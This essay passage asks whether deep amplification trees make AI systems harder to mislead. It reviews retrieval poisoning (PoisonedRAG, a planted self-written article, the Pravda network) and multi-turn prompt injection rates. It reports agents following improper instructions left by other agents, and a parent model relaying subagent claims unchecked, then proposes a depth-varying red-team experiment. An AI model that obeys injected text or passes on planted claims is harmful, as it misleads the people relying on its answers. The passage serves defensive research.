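An adversary can mislead a tree without taking control of a node. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to a database of millions, and systems that looked up information in it gave the planted answer about 90% of the time. The researchers put the texts directly into the database, so they didn't test how hard it is to get a page to rank in a search engine.

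Such an attack can also take little effort. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reported that he had spent 20 minutes writing a false article about himself on his own website. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating its claims, although Claude was not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the article had no competing sources.

Researchers disagree about how often planted claims succeed on more contested subjects. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda, and reported that they repeated the claims about 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found disinformation in only 5% of the answers from four chatbots, and references to the Pravda sites in 8%. They argued that chatbots cite these sites mainly when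 reputable sources haven't covered a subject, and saw little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

The audits differ partly because they used different questions. NewsGuard's included leading questions and requests from people who wanted to spread the claim, which should produce more failures than ordinary use. Its later audit of false news claims found a rate of 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Some of the increase may therefore come from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined.

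Neither group measured how much effort it took to plant a claim, or whether the chatbots would have repeated it anyway. But a shortage of other sources would explain both the chatbots' references to Pravda and the ease of Germain's experiment. It would also make the drug question an easy target. Thousands of pages discuss common medicines, but only four may discuss an unusual combination like X and Y, and one of those belongs to the seller.

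### Whether depth would change the picture

A supporter of amplification can reply that all these results come from single models or shallow systems. In a deep tree, hostile text would have to survive splitting, rewording and comparison with other sources before it could affect the final answer. The author of a page also can't hold a conversation with the leaf that reads it, and conversation seems to help attackers. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% with longer exchanges. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Cisco sells security products, its attackers acted as users and not as web pages, and three of the 15 models were more vulnerable to single messages than to longer exchanges. Even so, a leaf that reads one page,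 answers and stops should be safer than an assistant that keeps talking to its attacker.

But some leaf has to read the outside text, however deep the tree is, and the published rates apply fairly directly to that leaf. The levels above it help only if they can resist or correct what it sends them. The evidence that they can is thin and varies by model. OpenAI tested whether agents would follow improper instructions that other agents appeared to have left on a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, but a parent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would offer little protection.

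Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review its safety assessment of Opus 5 against internal records. The review mentioned early signs that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without checking them, and that Anthropic had done little multi-agent testing. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to study settings with several agents. If parents often pass on claims unchecked, adding more parents will do little to make attacks harder.

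Extra layers of defence have also had uneven effects so far. Inspecting what the model reads made successful attacks on Opus 5 about a third as common in coding and about half as common in computer use. For Mythos 5 in coding, the same safeguard barely changed the success rate per attempt, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. These figures give reason to doubt that every added level of amplification would multiply the attacker's work by a similar amount, but they don't show that decomposition would fail, because a filter isn't a round of amplification.

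The objection that deep trees are untested therefore shows only that Christiano's hope could still be right. Anyone who wants to rely on a deep tree has to show that depth helps, especially since attackers can already use strong models to search for the tree's weak points.

### Measuring the attacker's cost

A useful experiment would vary only the depth of the tree. It could follow the design of *Adaptive Adversaries*, in which Jain, Hartmann and Li vary how many rounds the attacker gets and keep the scenarios, attackers, defenders and scoring the same. If they count only the first round, attacks succeed between 0% and 1% of the time, which would be misleading for a system that faces persistent attackers.

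Researchers could build amplification trees of one, two, three and four levels from the same model and give them the same questions about invented drugs. Teams of attackers would know the design and could practise on a copy. Each team would try to write a page that makes the tree give a chosen wrong answer in at least half of new runs. The researchers would record the number of attempts, the computing power and the hours of work this takes. They would test attack inputs and false claims separately, because deeper trees might stop one and not the other.

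Researchers need to test at least three depths to tell whether each added level multiplies the attacker's work or adds a fixed amount. If an attack takes 100 attempts against one level and 200 against two, the second level may have doubled the work or added 100 attempts. With four levels, doubling would give 800 attempts and adding would give 400. If the number of attempts stopped rising after a certain depth, that would be evidence of what Christiano called a fixed point, an attack that works at every level of scrutiny. If no team succeeded within its allotted attempts, the researchers would know only that an attack takes more attempts than that.

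Every practice run on a deeper tree uses more model calls, so an attack takes more computing power even if the tree is no harder to fool. The defender also needs more computing power to run a deeper tree. Counting the attacker's attempts separately from computing power would show whether depth makes the tree harder to fool. The researchers should also keep the number of leaves that see the hostile page the same at every depth.

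The last step would be to repeat the experiment with newer models as attackers, first against the old trees and then against trees built from the newer models. This would measure how fast attackers improve and whether better nodes keep up. Suppose the newer attackers need a tenth as many attempts, and each extra level doubles the number needed. The tree would need four more levels to be harder to attack than before, and with three children per node it would have 81 times as many leaves. Few designers could run a tree that large for every question, so they would have to distil it into a fast model and then test whether that model keeps the extra security.
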